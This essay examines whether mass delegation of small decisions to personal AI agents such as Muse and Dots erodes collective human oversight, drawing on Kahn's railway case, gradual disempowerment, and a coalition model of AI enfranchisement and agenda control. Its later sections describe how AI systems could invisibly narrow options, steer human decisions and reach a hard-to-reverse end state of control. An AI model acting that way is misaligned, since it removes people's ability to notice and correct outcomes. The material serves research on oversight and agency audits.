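# Whether mass delegation of small decisions to personal AI agents weakens human oversight of collective choices

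## What personal agents decide and what oversight means

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one person across that person's connected accounts, for example by sending email or buying things. A chatbot, by contrast, answers questions and leaves the user to act. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) gives the example of a message from a coworker. A chatbot can help draft the reply, while an agent can in theory read the message, work out what the user might want to answer and send it. Delegation means letting an agent make a decision that the person would otherwise have made. Millions of people have been able to do this from a phone since the autumn of 2026.

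Handing a small decision to a personal agent may be sensible for each person who does it. Researchers disagree about what happens when very many people do it at once, particularly about whether anyone still oversees the agents' combined results.

### Muse and Dots

Meta launched its agent Muse on 8 September 2026, at first only for adults in the United States. Muse reads email, books travel, fills in forms, negotiates for the user and pays with the user's card (Constantin, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, 2026). It keeps working after the user closes the app, remembers preferences between sessions and makes unprompted suggestions, but a permission system makes it ask before doing anything consequential. In a typical case from NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026), Bob Lindsey, a retired man in Houston, tried Muse by having it clear his old emails, and it also suggested a way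 to save him $50 without being asked.

Shopping is the most common use. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the average purchase was over $200 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale.

OpenAI unveiled its own agents, called Dots, on 29 September. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, comparing the experience to delegating work to an engineer or a chief of staff. A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. The examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026) are mostly domestic. In one, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the store's price-match policy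 and starts a refund request once the user approves. In others, it watches for apartments within a budget or helps rearrange shifts at a volunteer event. Because these examples are promotional, they are better evidence of what OpenAI wants people to delegate than of what people actually delegate.

A user can give a Dot, one of OpenAI's always-on AI agents, a standing assignment to watch the household's internet bill. The Dot can then flag a price rise and look for a better deal (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

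### How many people use them

Muse has more account holders than weekly users. Zuckerberg told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in the first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Internal Meta data cited in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* show that more than 4 million people use Muse in some way each week, and more than 3 million of them give it at least one prompt.

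The figure of 3 million weekly users is at least 20 days older than Zuckerberg's 10 million, since Hutchinson (2026) reported it on 1 October, alongside 5 million downloads, in *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users*. Dividing 3 million by 10 million would therefore probably understate how much Muse is used. Zuckerberg also told analysts that a quarter of adopters use Muse daily, which is about 2.5 million people if he meant everyone with an account.

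The weekly and daily figures matter more for oversight than the sign-ups, since people may open an account only out of curiosity. The difference between the 3 million and the 4 million suggests that about a million people used Muse in a given week without giving it an instruction. Some of them may only have been responding to its suggestions.

OpenAI released Dots in stages. It first offered them to subscribers on its Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month, then tested them in November with selected subscribers to the $20 Plus plan. On 2 December it opened them to Plus subscribers worldwide and made them available for the first time in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Computing costs had been the obstacle. OpenAI estimates that one of its newer models handles the harder everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost of the earlier flagship (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI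 ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). If costs keep falling like that, price will not hold back adoption for long.

Even so, 10 million accounts equal less than 3% of the population of the United States and Canada. Delegation large enough to move whole markets has mostly not happened yet, so much of the argument about it is a forecast.

### What makes a decision small

A decision counts as small when it matters little to the person, comes up often, and can usually be undone. Ordering groceries meets all three conditions. A $200 purchase matters more, but most shops accept returns.

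In a hypothetical example, a household buys its internet connection from a small regional company, which raises the monthly bill from $65 to $70. The household's agent, instructed to keep the bill down, detects the increase, finds a national provider charging $55, signs the household up and cancels the old contract. The household saves $180 a year. If the household dislikes the new connection, it can switch back, perhaps for a fee.

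Delegation takes over decisions that were already small, and it also makes some other decisions smaller by reducing the effort they take. Changing provider seems a poor example of a small decision because people rarely do it, but they rarely do it partly because comparing offers is tedious. An agent can reconsider the choice every month with no effort from the household, so a decision that used to come up every few years becomes routine.

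All of this describes the decision from the household's side. It tells us nothing about the sum of many such decisions, which can be large. Suppose the regional company has 400,000 customers, each paying $70 a month. Serving a customer costs $10 a month, and the network itself, with its cables and repair crews, costs $20 million a month however many people use it. Each customer then contributes $60 toward the network, and the company breaks even at

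20,000,000 / 60 ≈ 333,000 customers.

The company earns $4 million a month with 400,000 customers, but it loses money once about 67,000 have left. If agents carry out a million switches among the region's providers over a year, only one in fifteen needs to be a net departure from this company for it to start losing money. Raising prices to fill the gap would trigger the same instruction for the remaining households, and their agents would start looking for another provider too.

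When the company closes, everyone loses it as an option, including people who never used an agent and villages that no other provider reaches. The remaining providers have one fewer competitor and may raise prices, which would shrink the $180 saving. This doesn't prove that anything went wrong. The company may have been badly run, and it may have survived only because customers were reluctant to switch. People switching by hand could also have closed it, only more slowly. Still, the million switches together determined which providers survive, and no household was asked to decide that.

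### Choices by vote and choices by accumulation

A collective choice is an outcome for a group that results from many people's decisions. Voting is the familiar way to make one. If the towns in a region held a referendum on building a public broadband network, somebody would draft the question, and voters would know the date and that they were deciding for their neighbours as well as themselves. Officials would count the votes, and the losing side could ask for a recount or campaign for another vote.

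The closure of the regional company is the other kind of collective choice, which emerges from markets and habits. No one votes on it, and the people involved are usually thinking about their own bills. The result shows up in customer figures months after the decisions that produced it. Influence depends on spending, so a household with three connections counts for more than a household with one.

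Habit can push people toward using agents as much as price can. If most households deal with their providers through agents, providers have less reason to staff telephone lines, and someone who would rather phone finds that nobody answers. Meta expects a similar change in online shopping. Its chief financial officer, Susan Li, told analysts that the company is working with partners including Shopify and Walmart on a standard for consumers' agents to deal directly with businesses' agents. She expects the market to move away from agents that navigate websites as a human would. A shopper who has never used Muse could then find that shops put less work into their websites. Osmonbekov points out that the change would also give Meta more influence over which sellers people discover.

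Muse and Dots mainly affect choices of this second kind. A household might well ask its agent to summarise the arguments in the broadband referendum, and that summary could sway a vote, but a person still casts the ballot. In the market for internet connections, the agent itself can take the individual actions that together produce the result.

### Individual and collective oversight

Individual oversight is a person's ability to notice, judge and correct what their own agent does. Collective oversight is a group's ability to notice, contest and reverse the combined result of many decisions. The internet example shows that individual oversight, even when widespread, does not guarantee collective oversight.

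Suppose every household reads its agent's message about the cheaper offer, checks the terms, approves the switch and would reverse it if the connection were poor. Each household oversees its own agent well, but nobody counts how many customers are leaving the regional company. The first public sign of trouble is the company's closing notice, and by then it has laid off its repair crews and sold its equipment. A household that regrets the loss can no longer switch back. It also could not have done much on its own earlier, because it paid only $60 a month to a company that needed $20 million.

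A group can also oversee its collective choices when most of its members have stopped overseeing their own agents. Suppose that after a long run of good service, households no longer read their agents' messages, a lapse known as automation complacency. Agents move thousands of them onto a cheap plan that is too slow for video calls, and for months nobody works out why the calls keep failing. But the telecoms regulator, which collects switching figures every month, sees customers leaving the regional company and calls a public hearing. The towns then agree to pay to keep the network open in the villages that depend on it. The group has noticed the combined result of its members' choices, argued about it and changed it.

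A collapse of individual oversight would probably weaken collective oversight sooner or later, because regulators learn a good deal from complaints, and people who do not check their agents' decisions do not complain about them. But restoring individual oversight would not by itself provide collective oversight, because the screen on which a household approves a switch does not show what will happen to the company it is leaving.

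### Meaningful human control

Both kinds of oversight are abilities that people have. A related idea, meaningful human control, concerns the link between people and the system that acts for them. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it won wide support before anyone had defined it well. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They argued that having a human press the button does not guarantee control, because that person may not know what the system is doing, and that people can control a system without steering its every move. They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility to propose two conditions for meaningful human control.

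The first condition, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. One way to test this is to change the reasons and see whether the system's behaviour changes. If the household needs a reliable line because a grandparent sees a doctor by video, an agent that tracks the household's reasons will pass over a cheap but unstable connection. An agent that would have bought the $55 plan regardless does not meet the condition, even when the plan turns out fine.

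The second is tracing, which requires that for any outcome, at least one person involved in the system's design or use understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. In the household, this could be the parent who set up the agent, provided they understood that "keep the bill down" allowed it to sign a twelve-month contract. A parent who clicked through the set-up screens without understanding this is a poor candidate, and one would have to look instead to the people who designed the product.

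Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had weapons and self-driving cars in mind, where one system produces one outcome. Their conditions are harder to meet when extended to the combined effect of a million switches. Each agent may track its own household's reasons very well while the total doesn't track anyone's reasons about which providers the region should have. Tracing is also difficult, because some 67,000 households each contributed a small part to the closure and none of them foresaw it.

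Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, describe a related problem. They warn that when actions pass through chains of agents, platforms and tools, "attribution may survive technically while accountability disappears in practice." They want delegation to be visible and revocable, with each action clearly traceable to whoever authorised it. That would help a lot with oversight of a single switch, but it would trace the closure to 67,000 households, each of which authorised something harmless.

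Markets never met these conditions, and nobody answered for a provider's failure even when people switched by hand. But each of those switches passed through a person, who might have read in the local paper that the provider was struggling and decided to stay. An agent with an instruction about price would not act on such news unless the household had told it to. However, a company whose agents carry out a large share of the switches may be able to see the total as it builds up, which no household could. Tracing might then become easier than it used to be, if somebody required that company to answer for what it sees.

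### The question and three answers

The question is whether a group becomes less able to notice, contest and reverse the combined results of individually small decisions when many of its members let personal AI agents make them. The baseline is oversight when people made these decisions themselves, which was often poor. A good outcome, such as cheap internet for all, would not settle the question, because a group can lose the ability to contest or reverse an outcome it likes.

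Some researchers argue that mass delegation weakens human oversight, because small delegations add up until people have lost control of outcomes that nobody decided to hand over. Others reply that people stay in charge as long as they delegate within set limits on scope, spending, time or reversibility and make the remaining decisions themselves. A more hopeful view is that agents could give people more say in collective choices than they have now, by taking part on their behalf in matters they have no time to follow.

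## The argument that small delegations add up to lost control

The argument that mass delegation weakens oversight does not depend on anyone making a mistake or on any agent misbehaving. In the example of the regional internet company, every household got the cheaper connection it wanted. The argument has six steps:

1. Handing a small decision to an agent is reasonable for the person who does it.
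2. People who hand over a decision soon stop paying attention to it.
3. Many outcomes that matter to a group, such as which companies survive, are by-products of small decisions that people make for other reasons.
4. So once agents make most of these decisions, nobody has chosen the combined result and nobody is watching it.
5. The combined result becomes costlier to reverse the longer it lasts.
6. So the group becomes less able to notice, contest and reverse it.

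Four of these claims are empirical and two are inferences. The empirical ones are that the handovers are reasonable, that attention fades, that group outcomes are by-products, and that reversal gets harder.

The claim about by-products has the most support because it describes how markets ordinarily work. Whether a handover is reasonable depends on the agent's quality and price, but for many purchases it probably is. That also explains why nobody holds back. A household that refuses to delegate gives up its $180 a year, and the regional company closes anyway. The difficulty of reversal varies between markets. A shoe shop can reopen within months, while a cable network that has sold its equipment may never return. The claim about attention is the least certain of the four, and a lot depends on it. Nobody chose the combined result of a market before AI either, so delegation can weaken oversight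 only by reducing what people notice or by making results harder to reverse.

The argument also needs the empirical premise that no institution takes over the watching that individuals have given up. Without it, the conclusion that nobody is watching doesn't follow, because a regulator may be. Governments have more influence over whether this premise is true than over the others, because they can require companies to report the figures.

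### Kahn's railway

The economist Alfred Kahn described the same pattern, without AI, in "The Tyranny of Small Decisions", a 1966 essay in the journal *Kyklos*. Kahn taught at Cornell University in Ithaca, New York, and he took the idea from the town's loss of its passenger trains. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), the railway was the only reliable way to reach Ithaca in all seasons and weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The trains did not earn enough to continue, and the railway closed the line in May 1959, to the dismay of its commuters.

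Kahn argued that each trip by car was also a small, unintended vote for getting rid of the trains. A traveller who took the car on a sunny morning assumed that the train would still be there in the next snowstorm. Residents valued having the trains available even on days when they did not use them, but the railway sold only trips, so its revenue did not reflect that value.

Some invented numbers show how this can go wrong. Suppose ticket sales fall $200,000 a year short of what the trains cost, and 10,000 residents would each pay $30 a year just to know that a train will run when the roads are icy. Keeping the line is then worth

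10,000 × $30 = $300,000 a year,

which is more than the shortfall. A charge of $20 per resident would cover the loss and leave everyone $10 better off. But the station has no such thing to sell. A resident who spends $30 on tickets for unwanted trips hardly reduces the shortfall, and the line still closes.

This happens only when a service has large fixed costs and is hard to restart, and when people value having it beyond what they pay to use it. Most closures don't meet these conditions. For example, a town that loses its last video rental shop has probably lost nothing that people would have paid to keep.

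Futility Closet describes the end of the trains as an outcome no one preferred. The commuters' dismay is weak evidence for this, because people can be sorry to lose something they would not have paid $20 a year to keep. The case illustrates the mechanism better than it proves that Ithaca made a mistake.

The remedy is to offer people the large choice directly. The website Living Economics describes this as giving consumers the full range of feasible and desirable alternatives "in a big discrete bundle". In Ithaca, that could have been a vote on whether to pay the charge. Living Economics says that markets package small decisions and only governments can offer voters big ones. Governments often fail to do so because special interests influence them or they do not foresee the problem.

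### What agents add

Kahn's travellers lost their railway even though they chose how to make each trip themselves. Still, a commuter who drove past a nearly empty platform every morning could guess that the trains were in trouble. If an agent compares the options and books the journey, the commuter may never learn of the empty platform or the shrinking timetable unless the agent mentions them.

Agents also remove inertia. Some people take the train out of habit, even on days when the bus would suit them slightly better, and their fares help keep the line open. The line loses those fares when an agent looks for the best option on each trip. Removing inertia is useful when it was keeping a bad company in business, but it can also take away something the town wanted and had no other way to pay for.

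Even people who are watching may have too little time to respond if agents speed up a change. The regional internet company in the earlier example becomes unprofitable after a net loss of about 67,000 customers. If it loses 4,000 a month, that takes about 17 months. If agents raise the figure to 20,000 a month, it takes less than three and a half. A public hearing that takes six months to arrange would then come too late, though it would come in plenty of time at the slower rate.

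A resident could tell the agent to book the train at least twice a month so that the line survives. Passengers could never express that wish so explicitly by buying tickets. But the trips would be slower and less comfortable, and the instruction would make almost no difference unless thousands of others gave it too. The resident is in the same position as Kahn's travellers, except that the agent makes the travel arrangements.

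### How much people have really handed over

It is hard to say how far attention has already faded, partly because researchers define delegation differently. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) uses a strict definition, under which a person delegates when they adopt an AI's recommendation, interpretation or framing in a consequential decision with little independent checking, little comparison with alternatives, or less deliberation of their own. Asking an AI for background information does not count.

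By this definition, a household that carefully reads the terms of a new internet contract before approving it has not delegated the choice, even if its agent did nearly all the work. A parent who asks a chatbot whether a child's fever needs a doctor and follows the answer without checking it has delegated, even though the chatbot took no action. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno are mainly concerned with advice about health, law, money and personal life. Ordering groceries does not meet their definition because it is not consequential for the person doing it. Their work therefore bears only indirectly on small purchases, which become consequential when added together.

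If delegation by definition involves less checking and less deliberation, then attention necessarily fades when people delegate, and the empirical question is how many handovers count as delegation. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno say that the evidence is insufficient to tell. Most of the studies they cite measured people's intentions, willingness or self-reported use, and few observed anyone relying on AI in a consequential decision. Meta's figures for Muse don't answer the question either, because they count users and prompts but don't measure how closely anyone checked the results.

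Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno propose ways to test this worry. Researchers could measure how often people follow an AI's recommendation when it conflicts with their own earlier view or with expert advice. They could also track people over time to see whether they search less, spend less time considering alternatives or ask for fewer second opinions. If people repeatedly consulted AI but still deliberated as much as before, that would count against the worry.

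Their reasons for worry apply unevenly to personal agents. They point out that delegation to a doctor or lawyer is partial, open to challenge and subject to professional accountability, whereas an AI may give a single answer with opaque reasoning and nobody liable for it. This is partly too pessimistic about purchases, because most shops accept returns. The worry applies better to the options an agent rejects, since a household sees the $55 offer its agent recommends but may never see the eleven others.

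They also warn that AI systems carry values from their training and their developers' decisions, and that users who assume the output is neutral may adopt those values without knowing it. These values can have little effect on a search for the cheapest connection but a large effect on a search for a nice hotel, because the agent must decide what "nice" means.

They also worry about a feedback loop in which AI shapes people's behaviour and developers then train new AI on records of that behaviour. A similar loop in shopping could make it harder for a group to notice a problem, because companies and officials often treat purchases as evidence of what people want. If agents made the purchases, the records would partly show what the agents favoured, and anyone checking whether customers were content could mistake that for what the customers wanted.

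Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno do not conclude that delegation is generally harmful. They note that AI advice can improve poor decisions and reach people who cannot afford a professional, and that any judgement depends on what those people would otherwise have done.

### Institutions that depend on people

A more ambitious version of the argument is the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, which holds that humans lose influence over society when AI replaces human activity in many small steps. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues set it out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In their account, economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot function without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.

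This dependence gives people leverage. A strike works because it stops the factory. If machines can run the factory, a strike costs its owner nothing. Competition spreads automation, because a company that keeps its expensive human workers loses business to one that replaces them. Losses in one area can then cause losses in another. People without wages pay less tax and have less to spend, while the companies that replaced them have more money for lobbying. All of this can happen without any AI system seeking power.

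Oil-rich states are a partial precedent. Political scientists have long argued that governments with large oil revenues answer less to their citizens because they need less tax from them. Pensioners seem to be a counterexample. They do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them generously because they vote in large numbers. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that pensioners' votes matter only because human officials, judges and police uphold election results, and that AI could replace many of them.

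Another objection is that people with capable AI advisers would see the danger early and act on it. That may be right where one government can act for everyone. It is less convincing where many companies or countries compete, since those that see the danger still fall behind competitors if they hold back alone.

Only part of this mechanism applies when an agent spends a person's own money on that person's behalf. The shopper keeps an income and the leverage that comes with it, while a worker replaced by a machine loses both. The seller still needs the shopper's money, and loses the sale whether the shopper or the agent cancels the order.

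Delegation can weaken the connection between shoppers' reasons and where their money goes. Imagine a retailer with a million customers, 200,000 of whom would shop elsewhere if they remembered, at the moment of buying, how it treats its warehouse staff. If they have told their agents only to find the lowest price, the agents keep buying from the retailer and it loses none of them. The retailer still depends on their money as much as before, but their objections put no pressure on it. They could also tell their agents never to buy from that retailer, and an agent that followed the instruction would be more reliable than a shopper's memory. So delegation could make boycotts weaker or stronger, depending on whether people tell their agents what they care about besides price.

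Personal agents have much less effect on the leverage people get from working and voting. An agent that books a holiday mostly replaces the user's own unpaid effort, although some travel agents and call-centre workers may lose their jobs. Users still cast their own ballots. If AI took over most paid work, people would have less money for their agents to spend, but this would happen even if everyone did their own shopping. Much of the evidence for gradual disempowerment would therefore have little bearing on whether personal agents weaken oversight.

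### How 272 experts rated the risk

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts rate anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. The researchers defined one of the risks, loss of human agency and autonomy, to include people delegating key decisions to AI. Of the participants, 127 had expertise in this risk, the joint third-highest number for any of the 24.

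For each risk in their own fields, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm to show how likely each level was over the following five years. The most severe level, catastrophic, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or global democratic collapse. Loss of agency was not among the five risks with the highest expected severity, or among the five that experts most often picked as a top concern. The experts put the chance of loss of agency causing a catastrophe by 2030 at between 5% and 10% if governments and organisations take practical, cost-effective precautions.

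That is a high number for a catastrophe, but it does not measure the risk from small delegations, because the definition covers key decisions and the experts gave their ratings before Muse or Dots existed. The scale also suits sudden disasters better than slow change. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture severe harm from security threats than from gradual social shifts. A region permanently losing its only broadband network would rate very low on a scale that runs up to a million deaths. On the other hand, the ratings could be too high, because people who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be more worried than their colleagues.

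The experts' written comments are closer to the argument. One expert expected society to lose track of millions of autonomous agents and come to depend on them so heavily that people could not "just turn it off". This expert thought the problem would be neglected over the next five years, even though those years might offer the only good chance of avoiding the worst outcomes. The comment describes both fading attention and the difficulty of reversing course, but it is one person's forecast.

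Another expert held users primarily responsible for losses of agency and wanted them to learn to delegate more carefully. For AI risks in general, the panel as a whole instead put most of the responsibility on the developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. It rated users as highly vulnerable to nearly all of these risks. The panel's view is more convincing for the combined results of small decisions, since no household can control those results by being careful.

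### The firms that run the agents

The experts were more worried about power centralization, the concentration of power and resources in the groups that own or control powerful AI. They gave it an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and organisations carried on as usual, and 11% with practical precautions. One participant connected the two worries, saying that people delegate more and more decisions to tools owned by two leading AI companies, which increases those companies' influence.

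This suggests an objection to the argument about small delegations. On this view, the power people give up would pass to the people and firms who run the agents, not to AI. A firm whose agents handled most of the switches between internet providers could track the total number of switches and also decide which providers survive, by changing how its agents rank offers. Meta's planned fee on sales through Muse would give it a financial interest in such rankings.

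If the objection is right, someone did choose or watch the combined result, and the conclusion changes from humans losing control to most people losing control to a few. This is not much better for the households. They are no more able to notice or contest the closure than before, and they now face a company that may profit from it.

But the objection does change what a group could do about the problem, because a firm can be sued or regulated in a way that a million unconnected decisions cannot. A regulator could demand the firm's switching figures, forbid it to favour sellers who pay a fee, or require it to let users move their instructions and records to a competing agent. The firm also has money and lawyers to resist such measures, so reversal might become technically simpler but politically harder.

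Which version is closer to the truth depends on who ends up running the agents. If many firms compete and none has a large share, the combined result of small decisions could change without anyone directing it, as happened in Ithaca. One or two firms that served most households could direct it, though Muse is still far too small for Meta to do so in most markets.

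## A formal model of who decides

A way to measure who decides would make it easier to tell whether power is passing to AI systems, to a few firms or to nobody in particular. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose one in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. Alvin Moon is a mathematician and Benjamin Boudreaux a policy researcher at RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions, to track how the power to decide shifts as AI systems take part.

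### Decisive and minimal coalitions

A coalition is any set of a group's members. It is decisive if its members can settle the group's choice by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. *Minimal Stable Voting Rules* (2025) traces the idea to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded game theory.

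Imagine a committee of five people that chooses an internet provider for a town's schools by majority vote. Any three members who agree can decide. There are ten ways to pick three members out of five, five ways to pick four, and one way to pick all five, so the committee has

10 + 5 + 1 = 16 decisive coalitions.

Only the ten groups of three are minimal, because a group of four can lose a member and still win.

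Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their mix of humans and AIs. In this committee the distribution is even, since each member belongs to six of the ten minimal coalitions. Each minimal coalition has three members, the number who have to agree, and all of them are human.

One metric can change while others stay the same. If the town gave the chair a veto, every minimal coalition would consist of the chair and two other members. These six coalitions would still have three members each, all human, but the distribution would become uneven because the chair would belong to all six and every other member to only three.

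### Disenfranchisement

The model has three pathways by which AI reduces human agency. In one, human disenfranchisement, fewer people hold decision-making roles. Suppose two committee members retire and the town leaves their seats empty because an AI system now reads the bids and drafts the contracts. Any two of the remaining three members can decide, so there are three minimal coalitions of two people each, down from three people each before the retirements. Checking only for AI members would miss this change, because everyone who votes is still human.

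A smaller committee isn't necessarily worse, and towns shrink committees for many reasons. The metric shows that fewer people now need to agree, but not whether AI is the cause.

People can also keep their official roles after they have stopped making the decisions. *When the Machine Decides* (2026), an opinion piece in The Washington Stand by Robert Maginnis of the Family Research Council, a Christian advocacy group, gives the example of a bank where an algorithm determines whether a loan goes through but the form still carries a human signature. A count of signatures would classify that decision as human. The metrics are useful only if they cover the people who could actually have decided otherwise, and those people are harder to count than official members.

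### AI enfranchisement

In AI enfranchisement, AI systems become members of the deciding group. If the town hands the committee's seats to AIs one at a time, there are always ten minimal coalitions of three members, but their composition changes:

| Seats held by AIs | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
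| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AIs on the committee, the humans can still decide without an AI's vote, but only if all three humans agree. With three AIs, the humans always need at least one AI's vote, and the AIs can decide everything if they agree. Each step replaces one member, so no step looks more drastic than the one before. Moon and Boudreaux argue that tracking the metrics over time would help detect this kind of nonlinear change.

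An AI can have this effect without an official seat, because a member who always votes as the AI recommends has in practice given it a vote.

The table counts each AI as a separate member, which understates the change if the AIs are copies of one model and nearly always agree. An older measure, the Penrose-Banzhaf index, shows the effect of this agreement. It is the chance that a member casts the deciding vote when all the others vote at random, and is one of several measures of influence surveyed in *Voting Power*. On the all-human committee, a member's vote decides the matter when the other four split two against two, which happens in 6 of 16 cases, or 37.5%. If two AIs that always vote the same way replace two of the humans, a remaining human's vote decides only when the AIs are on one side and the other two humans are on the other. That happens in 2 of 8 cases, or 25%. If the two AIs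 voted independently, the figure would still be 37.5%.

### Agenda control

In AI agenda control, an AI system has no vote but shapes which options reach the voters. Suppose ten providers bid for the schools' contract, an AI cuts the bids to two, and five humans vote on those. The committee still has ten minimal coalitions of three humans each. If the three metrics cover only the final vote, their values are the same as before the AI was introduced.

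Yet the AI may have largely determined the outcome. Suppose the committee's head-to-head votes would rank the ten bids, with each bid beating every bid below it. If the AI puts forward only the ninth and tenth, the ninth wins a free and fair vote. By pairing a bid with a lower-ranked one, the AI can get any bid accepted except the tenth.

The metrics can measure this if they cover all ten bids. Even if the five humans are unanimous, they can't choose any of the eight bids the AI left out. No coalition of humans is still decisive between the best bid and the ninth, because that choice never comes to a vote.

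An AI can also control the outcome by setting the order of votes, even if it hides nothing. Suppose a committee of five is choosing between a cheap bid, a fast one and a reliable one, and members always vote for the bid they prefer. Two members rank the bids cheap, fast, reliable. Two rank them fast, reliable, cheap, and one ranks them reliable, cheap, fast. The cheap bid then beats the fast one by 3 to 2, the fast bid beats the reliable one by 4 to 1, and the reliable bid beats the cheap one by 3 to 2. If the committee votes on two bids and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order can choose the provider.

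In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), a RAND interview about the model, Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the pathways and "practically invisible", because people don't know about options that have already disappeared. The same concern arises in military planning. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says policymakers have paid little attention to AI that advises commanders because they presume it preserves human judgment. It argues that such systems instead shape the choice before a human is involved, and that their recommendations are hard to verify under time pressure.

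Town clerks were drawing up shortlists long before AI, and a committee facing a thousand bids would have less real choice without one. A clerk can also favour a friend's company. Oversight depends on whether the committee can see what the clerk or the AI left out, ask why, and put a bid back on the list.

### The end state

Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state of agency erosion, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. The committee would reach this state if the town let one AI system settle every question alone. With three AIs and two humans, the committee has not reached it, because there are still ten minimal coalitions and a human's vote can decide when the AIs disagree.

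The end state, in which only one minimal coalition remains, is a loss for humans when that coalition leaves out most or all of them. By the standard definition, a jury that must be unanimous also has only one minimal coalition, but it consists of all twelve jurors, and nobody would say that they have lost their agency. An auditor would therefore have to check the coalition's size and composition as well as the number of minimal coalitions.

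The end state is closely related to Arrow's theorem, the best-known result in social choice theory. Kenneth Arrow set out conditions that a method of combining people's rankings might reasonably have to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains that the method must handle any rankings people might have, respect unanimous preferences, and compare two options only by how people rank those two. It must also have no dictator, a person whose strict preferences always become the group's. Except in the simplest cases, no method meets all of these conditions.

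*Arrovian juntas*, a mathematical paper on voting systems, describes a smallest decisive set of people who can impose any preference they all share, and who can each veto the others. If the system must always produce a strict ranking, this set can contain only one person, because two people with vetoes who disagreed would leave the options unranked. That person is Arrow's dictator, who alone is decisive for every choice.

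But Arrow's theorem gives no reason to expect power to drift toward a dictator. It concerns which voting methods are logically possible, whereas Moon and Boudreaux study how power moves over time. The school committee avoids a dictator by accepting that majority votes sometimes form a cycle, as they did with the cheap, fast and reliable bids.

### Why the loss might be permanent

Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to leave the end state. The AIs would be in control, so they would have to decide to give power back. People who had come to depend on them might no longer have the skills to take over. Removing AI systems from many decision-making structures at once would also be costly and complex.

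These reasons concern people and institutions, so counting coalitions can't establish them. A committee with five AI members is much less worrying than the table suggests if the town council can dismiss the AIs next spring, while a committee with two may be more worrying if nobody in the town remembers how to judge a bid.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) formally separates the two issues. One quantity, between 0 and 1, measures humans' effective influence at a given time. Another is the probability that people keep or regain meaningful agency once a hazardous process is under way. On this view, the existential concern is that people permanently lose the means to revise the arrangements, and AI doing work that people used to do is not enough to cause that loss. With the committee of five AIs under a watchful council, humans would have little current influence but a good chance of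 recovery. Moon and Boudreaux's coalition metrics mainly measure current influence. For recovery, they recommend that organisations test their ability to restore human decision-making, which would require keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge.

### Agency audits

RAND is developing what Boudreaux calls agency audits, which governments, companies or researchers could use to assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making. Developers already test new models for risks such as helping with cyberattacks, but Moon and Boudreaux say that existing evaluations do not assess structural effects on who decides. *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by testing how well AI assistants support human agency. But an assistant could treat every user respectfully and still leave a group with less control over the combined result of its members'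 decisions.

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. The override rate is the easiest of these to collect but perhaps the hardest to interpret, because a committee that accepts 95% of an AI's recommendations may have stopped evaluating them, or the recommendations may be good.

A randomised experiment can tell these explanations apart. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. Four steps in the analysis and the final recommendation each had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The specialists did not know this. Because the agent's preference was random, a specialist relying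 only on independent judgment would have matched it about half the time. At the four analytical steps, the specialists matched it 86% of the time.

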